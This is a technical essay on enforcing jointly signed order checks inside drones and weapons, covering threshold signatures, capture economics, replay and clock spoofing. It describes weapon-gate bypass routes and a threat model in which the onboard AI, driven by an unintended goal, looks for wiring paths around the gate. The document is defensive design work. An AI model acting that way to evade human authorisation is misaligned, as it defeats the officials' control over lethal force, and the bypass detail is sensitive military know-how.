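# Enforcing Signed-Order Checks Inside Drones, Vessels and Weapons Against Capture and Tampering

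## The order check and what it has to withstand

An order check is a test that hardware inside an autonomous weapon runs before the weapon can take a protected action, such as arming its warhead. This hardware, called the gate, checks that the order for the action has a valid digital signature. Without one, the gate keeps the action blocked, even if the weapon's software calls for it. In the version discussed here, several officials must produce the signature together.

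Signed-order checks are meant to address two problems. Armies lose equipment, and whoever picks it up can often use it. And a force made up largely of machines has few soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order, so whoever controls the machines comes close to controlling the force. The open literature appears to describe no fielded conventional weapon that checks for jointly signed orders, so most of the evidence comes from components (signature schemes, security chips and fuzes) or related systems, such as the coded locks in nuclear weapons.

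### From the officials to the fuze

Suppose five officials hold signing keys and any three of them can authorise a particular drone to arm. The order is a short message that specifies the drone, the action, the area and the start and end times. Three officials read and approve it, and each runs a computation on it with a secret that stays on their own device. A combiner, which can be an ordinary computer, merges the three results into one signature.

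Signatures of this kind use a private key to make signatures and a public key that can only test them. On a weapon, the public key is the verification key. In the Schnorr scheme, a common design, the private key is a number x and the verification key is Y = x·G, where G is a fixed element of a mathematical group in which computing Y from x is easy but recovering x from Y is infeasible for today's computers. To sign a message m, the signer picks a fresh random number k, computes R = k·G, hashes R, Y and m together into a number c, and sends R and z = k + c·x. The verifier recomputes c and tests whether z·G = R + c·Y. Changing even one character of the order changes c, so the test fails.

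A threshold signature splits x among n people so that any t of them can sign and fewer cannot. The value of a random polynomial of degree t − 1 at zero is set to x, and each official gets a different point elsewhere on the curve. With t = 2 the curve is a straight line, so two points determine it, but a single point is consistent with every possible x. Any t points yield x as a weighted sum, and z depends linearly on x, so each official can compute a slice of z from one point and the combiner can add the slices without anyone reassembling x. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) define the field by this feature. Several parties carry out the key's operation without ever combining the key in one place, and the result stays secure as long as the number of corrupted parties does not exceed a set limit.

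The best-known threshold signing protocol is FROST. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies it for general use. The signers exchange two rounds of messages, and each uses a second random number, which ties every contribution to one message and one group of signers. The drone still holds one verification key, receives one signature and tests the same equation as before. An earlier draft, IRTF's *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST* (2022), describes signatures compatible with an existing specification for ordinary single-signer signatures. A designer could therefore put a standard verifier in the weapon and leave decisions about who signs to the other end of the link.

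Signing is less settled than verification. NIST, the US standards agency, is still collecting proposals for threshold schemes and scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October 2026. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) hardens a FROST variant because the original variant meets only one of the weaker formal definitions of unforgeability. Key generation is another weak point. If one machine generates x and deals out the points, it briefly holds the whole key. The officials can avoid this by running a protocol that creates the shares separately. A valid signature proves only that t shares were used, so three officials who conspire, or someone with three stolen devices, can produce a valid order.

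Some joint signature schemes require a drone to store much more than a verification key. Wright, Abadi and Puthoor (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices*, consider almost exactly this case, a search-and-rescue drone fleet whose instructions several controllers sign together. Their schemes, which they say might be better named "transferable Message Authentication Codes", resist an attacker with unlimited computing power. However, every receiver must store secret verification material, and the security definition covers only attackers who corrupt at most half the receivers. These are serious drawbacks for a fleet that an enemy may capture one drone at a time. The speed results are more encouraging. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, verification usually took no more than about 150 milliseconds, although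 the slowest configuration needed about two seconds.

The signed order can reach the drone by radio, by satellite or on a memory card before take-off. The route needs no protection against tampering, since any change to the order invalidates the signature. An enemy can still jam the order, or record it and present it again later (replay). So besides verifying the signature, the gate has to check the order against its own serial number and a trustworthy measure of time.

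A good place to store the verification key is a secure element, a small chip, also used in bank cards, that stores keys and performs cryptography while resisting physical attack. The verification key does not have to be secret, but it must be protected from replacement, because anyone who can overwrite it with their own key can sign orders that the gate will accept.

The gate ultimately controls the safe-and-arm device, the part of a fuze that keeps the explosive train interrupted or unpowered until set conditions hold. *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a set of briefing slides, describes a fuze's two jobs as keeping the munition safe from the stockpile to the target and setting off the warhead there. Since the Second World War, designers have required two independent physical signs of launch before arming. The US safety standard, in the revision *MIL-STD-1316E*, defines a fuze as armed once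 any firing stimulus can make it function. A fuze with a mechanical barrier is armed when the barrier would fail to stop the explosion at least 0.5 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence, while one without a barrier is armed when the available energy reaches the most the initiator can take without firing.

These conditions guard against accidents, but not against a thief who launches the drone normally, because the fuze then senses a genuine launch. An order check would add another condition in series, so that without a valid signature there would be no power to move the barrier or charge the firing circuit.

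### Where the idea comes from

In the summer of 2014, ISIS captured Mosul and three Iraqi divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. In response, Jonathan Zittrain, who directed Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, wrote *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* for Scientific American. He proposed that weapons such as tanks and anti-aircraft missiles stop working after an expiry date unless they receive a coded renewal signal, built on ordinary signature technology. Renewals would go out routinely unless the weapon had been stolen. He considered three holders for the switch: the army that receives the weapons, the government that supplies them, and the UN Security Council. The Council could act only by a vote, which makes this option the closest he came to joint signing.

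In Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Zittrain was asked what would stop an armed group from breaking the lock. He granted that hackers often regard physical possession as "game over", and suggested judging a lock by the time and effort it takes to break. That is more useful than asking whether anyone can ever break it, because it can be measured in hours, tools and ruined units. He also argued that making weapons expire unless renewed is safe for the rightful owner, since a hacker could at most keep a weapon running past its expiry date. That is true of a hacker who attacks the lock, but someone who jams the renewals could still disable the rightful owner's tanks.

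Unlike an expiring missile, which works for its captor until the date passes, a missile with an order check does nothing until it receives a signed order. The drawback is that the rightful owner also needs a signed order for every protected action. Both designs are subject to Zittrain's warning that suppliers who trust the locks may hand out more weapons, which would leave the world worse off than having no locks if they turn out to be easy to get around.

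Zittrain was thinking of insurgents, but Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider a country's own armed forces. They mainly discuss AI chips in data centres, each with an attached processor that can prove what the chip has done or restrict what it will do, though a short passage extends the idea to drones. In a footnote they observe that if a country's military runs largely on AI, whoever controls those systems effectively controls the country, so hardware guarantees could matter at home for the chain of command, including democratic, civilian control. They prefer enforcement to verification alone for this domestic use, because a state can stop verifying at any moment.

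They also call the idea speculative and name the obstacle, which is building the controlling chip into the weapon so that nobody can easily swap it for an unrestricted one when war comes. Part of the difficulty is that they put the restriction in the chip that runs the AI, so replacing that chip removes both. They also note that such a chip could not easily detect whether it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone drops packages or bombs. A gate in the firing circuit avoids both problems, since it stays in place when the AI is replaced and works without identifying the platform's purpose. But someone could then swap the gate, so it also has to be hard to replace.

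*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to fully combining onboard hardware with joint approval. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA, registers each AI system to a responsible legal person and checks the system's actions against machine-readable rules before they happen. In a weapon, dedicated hardware would apply the rules, so a refusal would take effect even without a radio link. Designated classes of engagement would proceed only once enough named officers' systems had each contributed a share of a credential. The stated aim is to prevent any one compromised component from authorising force.

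The proposal covers capture in less detail. Command would revoke a captured device's credential, which warns other systems to reject it. The device stops when the revocation reaches it or when the limits loaded before launch expire. The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in alpine terrain, and lethal weapons are left to a later paper. The paper lists a formal threat model and empirical validation among its open questions, and discloses that two companies have applied for patents on the architecture. AULA is therefore evidence that people now propose such a check in some detail, but not that the hardware would withstand capture or tampering.

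### Four adversaries

A lock that takes a week of skilled work to open may be excellent or useless, depending on whether the attacker has a week to work on it. Four kinds of attacker matter for the order check, and they differ mainly in what they have in their possession.

An enemy who captures a unit has the hardware, a laboratory and perhaps months to work on it, but usually has few units and no drawings. A mistake that destroys the chip leaves one fewer unit to study. What the enemy learns from the first unit may make the tenth much easier to attack.

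A domestic faction is in nearly the opposite position. It might be a group of officers who hold bases but lack the signatures of the officials entitled to give orders. It has depots full of units, with the drawings, spare parts and technicians who normally service them, and may even have one or two of the keyholders. It probably lacks time, since a seizure of power needs many working weapons within days. A gate that takes two days to bypass could therefore stop a coup, though it would hardly delay a foreign laboratory. If the depot stocks blank gates, or the tool that loads verification keys into them, the bypass can take only as long as changing a part.

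A supplier can alter components before the device's defences are in place. An altered chip might accept a second key, or skip the order check when it receives a hidden cue. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors examine one finished device in a thousand in great detail, and calculate that this would give a 63 per cent chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same arithmetic, the chance for a batch of 50 is about 5 per cent. Both figures assume that inspectors recognise the alteration when they examine a compromised device. Aarne and Petrie add that weaknesses in physical defences may be harder to spot than weaknesses in cryptography.

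The onboard AI is another possible attacker. It may be the original controller, acting on an error or a goal nobody intended, or a different model that a captor or faction has installed. It can't physically tamper with the hardware, but it can use every data line the designers gave it, and it works at machine speed during the mission, when nobody is watching the circuit board. Against this attacker, the gate's physical casing matters less than whether the wiring leaves any path to the protected action that bypasses the gate.

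### Four goals

People who say that a weapon is "secure against capture" may mean any of four things. The first is that no one can forge orders, for this unit or for others. The second is that no one who captures a unit can use it, and this must include domestic factions. The third is that the unit leaks no secrets, whether keys, software or recorded imagery. The fourth is that an intact weapon in service takes no protected action without an order.

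A design can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Suppose a drone verifies signatures flawlessly in its flight software. A captor cannot use it to forge orders for the rest of the fleet, because it contains only a verification key. But the captor can load new software or run a wire to the detonator, and then use that drone without a signed order.

If the same test runs in a separate gate on the firing circuit, with only a few screws protecting it, the onboard AI can no longer get past it and the fourth goal may be met. The second goal still fails, because a technician with a soldering iron can bypass the gate in an afternoon.

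Secrecy is a separate requirement from enforcing the order check. Sealing the gate that checks orders does not protect mission recordings stored on an ordinary memory card beside it. A leak can also endanger other drones. If every drone in a fleet checks orders with the same shared secret, as older authentication codes do, a captor who extracts that secret from one wreck can forge orders for the whole fleet, even if the wreck itself still refuses to arm.

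## What capturing a signature-verifying weapon gives the captor

Digital signatures grew partly out of a problem with captured equipment. From 1952, a group under Horst Feistel at the Air Force Cambridge Research Center worked on telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones by radio. A radar sends a random challenge, and a friendly aircraft returns it encrypted with a secret key. An enemy can't reuse a recorded reply, because the challenge never repeats. But the radar needs the same key to check the reply, so an enemy who captures one radar and reads its keys can fool every other radar that uses them, as Diffie pointed out in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (1988).

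Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, wanted a device that could generate questions it couldn't answer and still check whether an answer was right. In a digital signature, the message is the question and the signature is the answer. A weapon that checks signed orders can likewise verify the signature on an order without being able to produce one.

### Why the captor cannot sign

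A captor who reads out every bit stored in a drone gets the program, the serial number, the verification key Y and perhaps some old orders with their signatures. The captor does not get the private key x or any official's share of x, because the drone never held them.

The captor could try to compute the private key x from the public key Y. In Diffie's 1988 figures for numbers of about 1,000 bits, computing Y from x took about 2,000 multiplications, while computing x from Y took more than 10³⁰ operations. Better algorithms have since reduced the work needed to find x, and many designers have moved to elliptic curves. On a typical 256-bit curve, the best known attacks using ordinary computers need about 2¹²⁸ steps. A billion machines, each doing a billion steps a second, would take around ten trillion years.

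Finding x is only one way to forge, so cryptographers define security more broadly, as a game. The attacker receives Y and takes over up to t − 1 of the n keyholders, learning their shares and controlling their devices. It then chooses messages, one after another, and watches the keyholders sign them. Finally it outputs a message m* and a signature σ*. It wins if the signature passes the test and m* is new:

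Verify(Y, m*, σ*) = 1, where m* is not among the messages already signed.

The scheme is unforgeable if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible probability of winning, meaning one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as keys get longer. *Threshold ECDSA with an Offline Recovery Party* (2020) uses essentially this definition and proves by reduction that its scheme, in which any two of three parties can sign, is unforgeable if the underlying single-signer ECDSA is. In the proof, a simulator plays the two honest parties, and if the attacker manages to forge a signature, the simulator obtains a forgery in ordinary ECDSA.

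The attacker in this game starts with the verification key and can collect as many genuine signed orders as it likes. A captured drone contains nothing more that would help the attacker forge an order, so the proof covers capture without any extra argument about hardware.

The guarantee depends on assumptions about the mathematics, the officials and their devices. Each scheme needs some problem to be hard: discrete logarithms for Schnorr signatures, a related problem for BLS signatures (described below), and lattice problems for newer designs such as *TALUS* (2026). The signing devices must also work properly, which for a Schnorr signature z = k + c·x includes using a fresh number k each time. If two orders use the same k, anyone who holds both can subtract one equation from the other to get the private key, x = (z₁ − z₂)/(c₁ − c₂). A captor could do this with old orders stored in a drone's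 memory.

Many proofs also assume that the attacker decides in advance which signers to corrupt. *TALUS* assumes this and leaves open the case of an attacker who chooses along the way. That case is closer to a real conspiracy, where the plotters watch who signs what before deciding whom to bribe or rob. *Ocior* (2025), a protocol for reaching agreement across a computer network, defines security for its threshold signatures against an attacker who can corrupt signers at any point. *UC4Free! Existing Threshold Signatures are UC Secure* (2026) includes this kind of corruption in its definitions, and proves that many existing schemes stay secure when run alongside other protocols.

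Forgery is harder to define when officials disagree. Suppose one official approves an order, the other four refuse, and a thief holds the device of one of the four. Only two shares support the order, so a three-of-five scheme should reject it. Some definitions treat a message as signed once any honest party begins signing it. They would not count a valid signature here as a forgery, so a scheme that meets them might still let the weapon accept the order. *Ocior* counts a valid signature as a forgery if the corrupted signers and those who contributed to that particular message total fewer than the threshold. Bellare, Tessaro and Zhu (2022) rank definitions of this sort by strength, and prove that threshold BLS and FROST meet some of the stronger ones but not the strongest.

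### What the proof leaves open

The theorem limits the chance that Verify(Y, m, σ) returns 1 for an order the officials never signed. But a captor wants a working weapon, and can get one without forging a signature.

One is to replace the verification key with the captor's own. The gate then works exactly as designed, for a new owner.

A captor can also disable the signature check. A conventional verifier produces a single yes or no, which another part of the weapon acts on. A captor who can change that answer, or make the other part ignore it, doesn't need a valid signature. Longer keys don't prevent this. Protection depends on how the chip and its connections are built, which laboratories can test by attacking real chips.

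The captor can also throw the gate away. Even if nobody could ever open or alter it, the airframe, motor, camera and warhead would still be there, and a captor who can supply another controller and firing circuit can use them. The price of an unauthorised weapon is therefore the cheapest of four costs:

min(forge an order, replace the key, remove the test, rebuild without the gate).

With forgery at around 2¹²⁸ steps, one of the other three will always set the price.

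All three require the captor to have the weapon in hand, but exploiting a programming error may not. The gate has to read an incoming order before it can reject it, and a mistake in the code that reads orders might let a malformed message take control without a valid signature. A captor can search one wreck for such a mistake at leisure, then exploit it by radio against drones still in service. This is the main exception to the count that follows, and a good reason to keep the verifying program very small.

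### Ten thousand drones, fifty captured

If an enemy captures 50 drones from a fleet of 10,000 identical ones, what it gains depends on what each drone stores. This example assumes that the enemy can eventually open a drone and read or alter what is inside, that it can reach the rest of the fleet by radio, and that the software has no exploitable errors.

In the first design, all the drones share one secret key with headquarters. Headquarters attaches a tag to each order, computed from the order and the key, and the drone recomputes the tag to check it. This is symmetric cryptography, in which the same key makes and checks the tag. Once the enemy opens one drone and reads the key, it can write valid orders for the other 9,999 and command them remotely. That includes the 49 captured drones it has not opened and the 9,950 still with their owner.

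In the second design, each drone has its own secret key. If the enemy opens drone 4471, it gets only the key to that drone, which it has already captured. The enemy cannot command any drones remotely, and it can use at most 50, each after separate work.

In the third design, every drone stores the same public verification key. The enemy again cannot command any drones remotely and can use at most 50, but only after working on each one.

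| What each drone stores | Drones the captor can command remotely | Drones usable only after work on each | What gives command of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret key for the fleet | 9,999 | 1 | One opened drone |
| Its own secret key | 0 | 50 | The owner's list of keys, or the master key behind it |
| A public verification key | 0 | 50 | Any three of the officials' five shares |

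The second and third designs protect equally well against capture. The advantage of public-key signatures is at headquarters. With separate secret keys, the owner must store all 10,000, or a master key from which a computer derives them, and anyone who steals either can command the fleet. Officials could split a master key among themselves, but computing tags jointly generally takes a much more demanding protocol than adding up partial Schnorr signatures. If the drones also had to authenticate one another with a separate key for every pair, the fleet would need about 50 million keys by Diffie's formula, n(n − 1)/2.

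Signatures are also better evidence than shared-key tags. Diffie describes a signature as something the receiver cannot forge and the sender cannot easily disavow. After an unlawful strike, a valid signature shows that at least three officials' key shares were used to sign the order, whereas a valid tag could have come from headquarters or from anyone who had read that drone's key.

The table counts the drones an enemy could use but not how long the work would take. A simple model is

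total work = F + N·h,

where F is the effort of working out a method, N is the number of drones and h is the work on each one. With one shared key the enemy pays F once and h is close to zero. In the other two designs it pays h every time. Suppose F is 2,000 hours and h is 10. Fifty drones then cost 2,500 hours, or 50 hours each, most of it spent on finding the method. These are invented figures, but they show that a protection which only makes the first break difficult loses value as the captor collects more drones.

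### Orders that supply something the weapon needs

Behind a gate that answers yes or no stands a complete weapon. A stronger design leaves something out, and the signed order supplies it.

The security researcher Steven Bellovin reached a related principle by studying public documents on permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks inside nuclear weapons. In the slides *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), he notes that the vital secret is not inside the module, so an attacker cannot learn how to arm the weapon by taking the lock apart. The lock must also interrupt a path that every weapon of its class has to use. An ordinary order check meets the first condition because the drone contains no signing key. But a captor who bypasses the check does not need one, so the missing secret needs to be something the weapon cannot work without.

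The simplest way to do this would be to encrypt part of the drone's software and put the decryption key in the order. But somebody would have to keep that key until the order was issued, and could release it without the other officials. Identity-based encryption removes this problem. It lets anyone encrypt a message to an ordinary string of text, using only a public key. The matching decryption key need not exist until the holder of a master secret computes it for that string.

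BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, fit this purpose because a signature on a string can also serve as the key that decrypts data encrypted to that string. Each official holds a share sᵢ of a secret s, and the public key is P = s·G₁, where G₁ is a fixed element of one mathematical group. To sign a text M, the officials hash it to an element H(M) of a second group. Each then contributes sᵢ·H(M), and a weighted sum of any t contributions gives the signature π = s·H(M).

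The construction also needs a pairing, a function e that takes one element from each group and satisfies e(a·A, b·B) = e(A, B)^(ab). In a basic version, the factory locks a value V to the text M in two steps. It picks a random number r and stores U = r·G₁ in the drone. It then computes e(P, H(M))^r, hashes the result into a mask, stores V combined with the mask, and deletes r and V. When π arrives, the drone computes

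e(U, π) = e(r·G₁, s·H(M)) = e(G₁, H(M))^(rs) = e(P, H(M))^r.

This recovers the mask, and with it V. A wrong signature produces a useless V, so the drone no longer needs a yes-or-no result from a verifier. The captor gains nothing by altering the verifier, because there is no such result to change.

A version of this already runs in public for a peaceful purpose. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) uses it to encrypt messages that open only at a chosen time. It relies on the League of Entropy, a network of 23 computers at the time of writing, run by companies, universities and foundations. Every 30 seconds the network jointly signs the current round number. Anyone can encrypt a message to a future round number, and the signature on that number unlocks it. The network's operators don't need to know that the message exists. Gailly and colleagues report that the network had run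 without downtime since 2020.

On a weapon, the text would describe an order instead of a round number. The factory has to know the text in advance, but nobody can predict the exact area and hour of a future mission. The factory could instead lock V to a standard phrase, such as "drone 4471, arming permitted, week 32", and store a separate locked copy for each week. The officials would then sign both that phrase and the detailed order. But the gate would still have to check the details in the ordinary way, and a captor who obtained the signed phrase could remove that check.

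The phrase should also name the individual drone. In *tlock*, anyone with the signature can decrypt, by design. With a shared phrase such as "all drones, week 32", the first lawful release would also unlock the 50 captured drones if the enemy picked up the broadcast. Naming each drone prevents this, but activating the remaining 9,950 then takes 9,950 joint signatures. Releasing drones in small groups would be a compromise.

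V itself should differ from drone to drone. If every drone in the fleet uses the same targeting program, an enemy who captures one after a lawful release may find the program unlocked in its memory and copy it into the other 50, even if each drone's copy was encrypted separately.

### Can the captor rebuild the missing part?

Encryption protects V only until the captor finds it, or an adequate substitute, elsewhere. A random 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, but if it protects a timing setting with a thousand plausible values, the captor can ignore the encryption and search for the setting directly.

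Withholding a secret from the captor may not protect a simple explosive charge, because the charge works with any suitable means of setting it off, and a competent captor can provide one. A secret number in the original firing circuit protects only that circuit. The design can stop a captor from using the drone as built, but probably not from reusing its warhead.

Bellovin's study suggests that the idea is difficult even for nuclear weapons. According to one popular theory, PALs encrypt the timing of the detonation sequence. He found no published evidence for this and noted that modern designs leave few variables to hide. He thought the hints in the literature better supported the theory that PALs interrupt the high-voltage supply to the detonators. He also reports that engineers built a prototype public-key PAL in the late 1980s, but it never entered service.

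Withholding software is more promising. A long-range missile whose terminal guidance stays encrypted until launch is worth much less to a captor who cannot write a replacement. The same applies to a drone whose value lies in a model trained to recognise particular targets. It applies much less to a cheap quadcopter, because a captor can load a freely available autopilot and steer by hand. Also, if the order is to arrive in flight, the designer cannot withhold the software needed for take-off, navigation and communication.

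### A faction with its own depots

A domestic faction faces the same four costs, but its N may be 5,000 rather than 50. It has little time once it acts, but it can prepare for months beforehand.

Suppose the drawings in a faction's depots reduce F, the time needed to find a method, from 2,000 hours to 200, while h, the time needed to convert each drone, stays at 10. Converting 5,000 drones then takes 50,200 hours. A hundred technicians working eight-hour days would need about 63 working days, and any of them might reveal the work in that time. If the gate is a plug-in module and the depot can get blank replacements, h might fall to a quarter of an hour. The total would then be 1,450 hours, and the same technicians would finish in under two days. For a foreign enemy with a handful of wrecks, most of the work is finding a method. Protection against a faction has to come from the work each drone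 requires and from control over spare parts.

Withholding a value helps less against the faction than against a captor abroad, who may be unable to rewrite a targeting program. The faction may be able to copy the program from a contractor's archive or a test drone. To prevent that, the state would have to keep those copies outside the armed forces' control, or make each drone depend on a value that nobody records. The second option would make ordinary repairs difficult.

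A faction with t officials on its side does not need to touch the drones. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), which concerns the joint control of assets, defines its forgery game so that such an attacker cannot win, because every approval it produces counts as properly authorised. The paper also defines attribution, the property that an attacker cannot make an approval appear to come from an honest member who never gave it. With attribution, investigators could later establish which officials' keys approved an order, which a single combined signature may not reveal.

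American officials drew a similar distinction in 1962, when President Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons. Bellovin quotes a partly declassified paper behind the decision. Its author expected the equipment to give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual, but claimed only that it would "deter" unauthorised use by military forces that already held the weapons.

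## Replayed and outdated orders on platforms without a link

If three officials sign an order that lets drone 4471 arm, the signature will still be valid after the drone returns from its mission, and ten years later, because the check uses only the order, the signature and the verification key. The result doesn't depend on the date, on how often the drone has received the order, or on which drone runs the check. An enemy who recorded the order can therefore transmit it again. A domestic faction may not need a recording, since headquarters keeps genuine orders from past operations and exercises.

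### Fields that tie an order to one use

The officials can prevent this by writing limits into the order before they sign it. The gate then checks each limit against information it holds itself.

| Field in the signed order | What the gate compares it with | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Unit or fleet identity | An identity number fixed in the gate | Using one drone's order on another |
| Sequence number | The highest number accepted so far | Using the same order twice |
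| Start time | The gate's clock | Using an order early |
| Expiry time | The gate's clock | Using an order late |
| Challenge | A random number the gate has just sent | Using an order signed before the gate asked |

A captor cannot change these fields without invalidating the signature, but may be able to change the values the gate compares them with. For example, if the identity number is stored in ordinary memory, the captor can set it to 4471 on all 50 captured drones, so that each passes the identity check on an order meant for drone 4471.

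### Challenge and response

With a live link, the gate can request a new order whenever it needs one. It generates a random number, stores it, and sends it along with the gate's identity. The officials copy the number into the order and sign it. When the order arrives, the gate verifies the signature, checks that the number matches, and deletes the stored number so it can't be used again. The gate rejects a recording of an earlier order because it contains a different number.

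This method needs no calendar clock or permanent memory. If the power fails, the gate loses the challenge and sends another. It does need a random number generator that never repeats a value. It also needs a time limit for the reply, such as ten minutes, which even a low-quality crystal oscillator can measure. Without the limit, an enemy could intercept a signed order and deliver it days later.

The method also needs a two-way link and three officials who answer while the drone waits. Jamming in either direction stops the exchange, and a vessel that transmits a challenge may reveal its position. An enemy who captures a drone can also forward its challenge to the officials, who will sign a fresh order if they don't know about the capture.

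### Counters

A drone that can receive but not transmit can use a counter instead. Headquarters numbers the orders for each unit, and the gate stores the highest number it has accepted, say 17. When order 18 arrives, the gate verifies the signature, checks that 18 is greater than 17, writes 18 to permanent memory and only then permits the action. If it permitted the action before writing, someone could cut the power in between and replay order 18. The gate has to accept skipped numbers because some orders never arrive.

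A captor can defeat the counter by copying the memory while it holds 17 and restoring the copy after each use. The platform therefore has to store the number in a monotonic counter, which is hardware that can only count upwards. Some secure elements have one, and so do trusted platform modules (TPMs), the security chips in many computers.

Even a perfect counter does not protect against delayed orders. If the enemy records order 18 while jamming the drone's receiver, they can send it to the drone later, at any time before the gate accepts a higher number. For a drone out of contact, that could take months.

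### Time windows

An expiry time limits how long an order can be delayed and still be accepted, even without a link. The gate accepts the order only between its start and expiry times, and a counter stops anyone from using it twice. The time checks depend on the platform's clock. A slow clock lets the gate accept expired orders, while a fast one makes it reject orders that are still valid and accept others too early.

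Most electronic clocks count the vibrations of a quartz crystal, and engineers express the crystal's error in parts per million (ppm). A 20 ppm error makes the clock drift by 86,400 × 0.00002 ≈ 1.7 seconds a day, or about 10.5 minutes a year. At 1 ppm, the drift is about 32 seconds a year.

The frequency of a real crystal also changes with temperature and age. In *It's Galileo time*, Ardizzon, Laurenti and colleagues added up the worst-case errors in manufacturers' data sheets for temperature-compensated crystals. Most of the crystals they examined should stay within 165 seconds of the correct time over two years, an average error of about 2.6 ppm. The calculation is for truck instruments and is not based on tests of the clocks, but it leaves a wide margin for a weapon whose orders stay valid for several hours.

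Drift is therefore a minor problem, but a captor can replace the crystal with a slower signal source or disconnect the clock's battery. The clock needs the same physical protection as the verification key.

### How one drone protocol handles replay

MAVLink, a messaging protocol for small drones and their ground stations, uses a timestamp as both a counter and a clock. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, each signed message carries a timestamp that counts in units of 10 microseconds from 1 January 2015. The timestamp must increase with every message from a given sender on a given link. The receiver also rejects any message whose timestamp is more than one minute behind the receiver's own.

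To cope with unreliable clocks, a device should save its timestamp at least once a minute. At start-up it uses the saved value or its system clock, whichever is later. A correctly signed message with a later timestamp moves the device's timestamp forward, and so can satellite time if the device has no clock. These rules stop the timestamp from going backwards, but a false satellite signal could push a drone's timestamp years ahead, and the drone would then reject genuine messages as too old. A signed message from the drone would move the ground station's timestamp forward to match, but if the drone can't transmit, its owner is locked out.

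According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* documentation, the open-source autopilot keeps its key and timestamp on a removable memory card and updates the stored timestamp during an orderly shutdown. Most operators pull out the battery instead, so at the next start the timestamp typically returns to its value from the day someone loaded the key. Until the autopilot receives a newer message or gets the time elsewhere, it may accept messages recorded since that day.

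An attacker could also record a message on one channel and replay it on another. To prevent this, MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* tells programmers to share one record of past timestamps among all channels.

MAVLink has further limits as a model for an order check. Its 48-bit "signature" is a tag made with a 32-byte shared key, so anyone who extracts the key from a captured platform can forge valid tags. PX4 leaves signing off by default and accepts every message if it finds no key, so removing the memory card that holds the key disables the protection. The designers accept this because they treat physical access as sufficient authority to change the settings. A gate built to withstand capture has to refuse every order when its key, counter or clock is missing.

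### Six months on the seabed

Suppose an underwater vehicle leaves port on 1 March and lies dormant on the seabed. It carries an order that permits arming from 06:00 on 1 September to 06:00 on 3 September. In the 184 days before that window opens, a 20 ppm clock drifts by about 5.3 minutes and a 1 ppm clock by about 16 seconds, neither of which matters much when the window lasts 48 hours.

If the power failed for 30 days in May and the clock then resumed from its last saved time, the clock would be 30 days slow. The vehicle would then accept the order between 1 and 3 October, a month late, even though no one had attacked it. The counter wouldn't prevent this, because the vehicle has never used the order.

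If the clock instead restarts at a factory date such as 1 January 1970, the gate will never accept the order. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (Campbell, 2026), a design study that has not been peer-reviewed, recommends treating any time before the start of the mission as a sign of tampering and withdrawing all authority. That rule catches a reset to 1970 but not the 30-day gap, because a clock that resumes in May still shows a date after 1 March.

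In a better design, the clock circuit would set a flag whenever it lost power, and the gate would reject every timed order until a fresh signed message cleared the flag. To get that message, the vehicle would have to surface or use an acoustic link, and send a challenge. The signed reply could also contain the correct time. If nobody answered, the vehicle would stay safe but could not carry out its timed orders. A separate battery would make it rare for the clock to lose power, and a captor who cut that battery would cause the gate to reject timed orders.

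### Time from satellites

Restoring the clock from navigation satellites may be easier, because a receiver works out the time along with its position, but the signals are faint and easy to jam, and an enemy can also imitate them (spoofing). Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* (2025) reports daily position errors of hundreds of kilometres around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. A spoofer could turn a platform's clock back so that it accepts an expired order, or forward so that it rejects a valid one.

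Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, authenticates the navigation data in its open signal through a service called OSNMA, which became operational on 24 July 2025. EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* describes it as the first such open service available worldwide. Since December 2025, all new trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a tachograph that supports OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

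In OSNMA, the operators create a chain of keys, each computed from the one before by a hash function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. They sign the last key and then use the others in reverse order. A satellite first broadcasts its data with a tag made from a key that is still secret, and later reveals the key. The receiver hashes this key until it reaches one it already trusts, then uses the revealed key to check the tag. Once the key is public, anyone can make tags with it, so the receiver must already know the approximate time to be sure that the tag arrived before the key was revealed.

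The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) require a clock uncertainty below 15 seconds for ordinary tags and below 165 seconds for special tags whose keys are released five minutes later. Above 165 seconds, a receiver must not use OSNMA. The underwater vehicle's 20 ppm clock would pass that limit after about 95 days. A receiver whose clock had lost power would have no basis for using the service.

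The guidelines warn that even when the data are genuine, the time computed from them is not authenticated, because an enemy can rebroadcast real signals late. Anderson, Lo and Walter (2024), in *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers*, describe a spoofer who gradually increases this delay until the receiver's clock is so far behind that it accepts forged data. They conclude that the receiver needs a separate clock that runs continuously and is never set from satellite signals. *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization* (2017) explains that, in general, a receiver of one-way signals can't detect such a delay because it can't measure the round-trip time.

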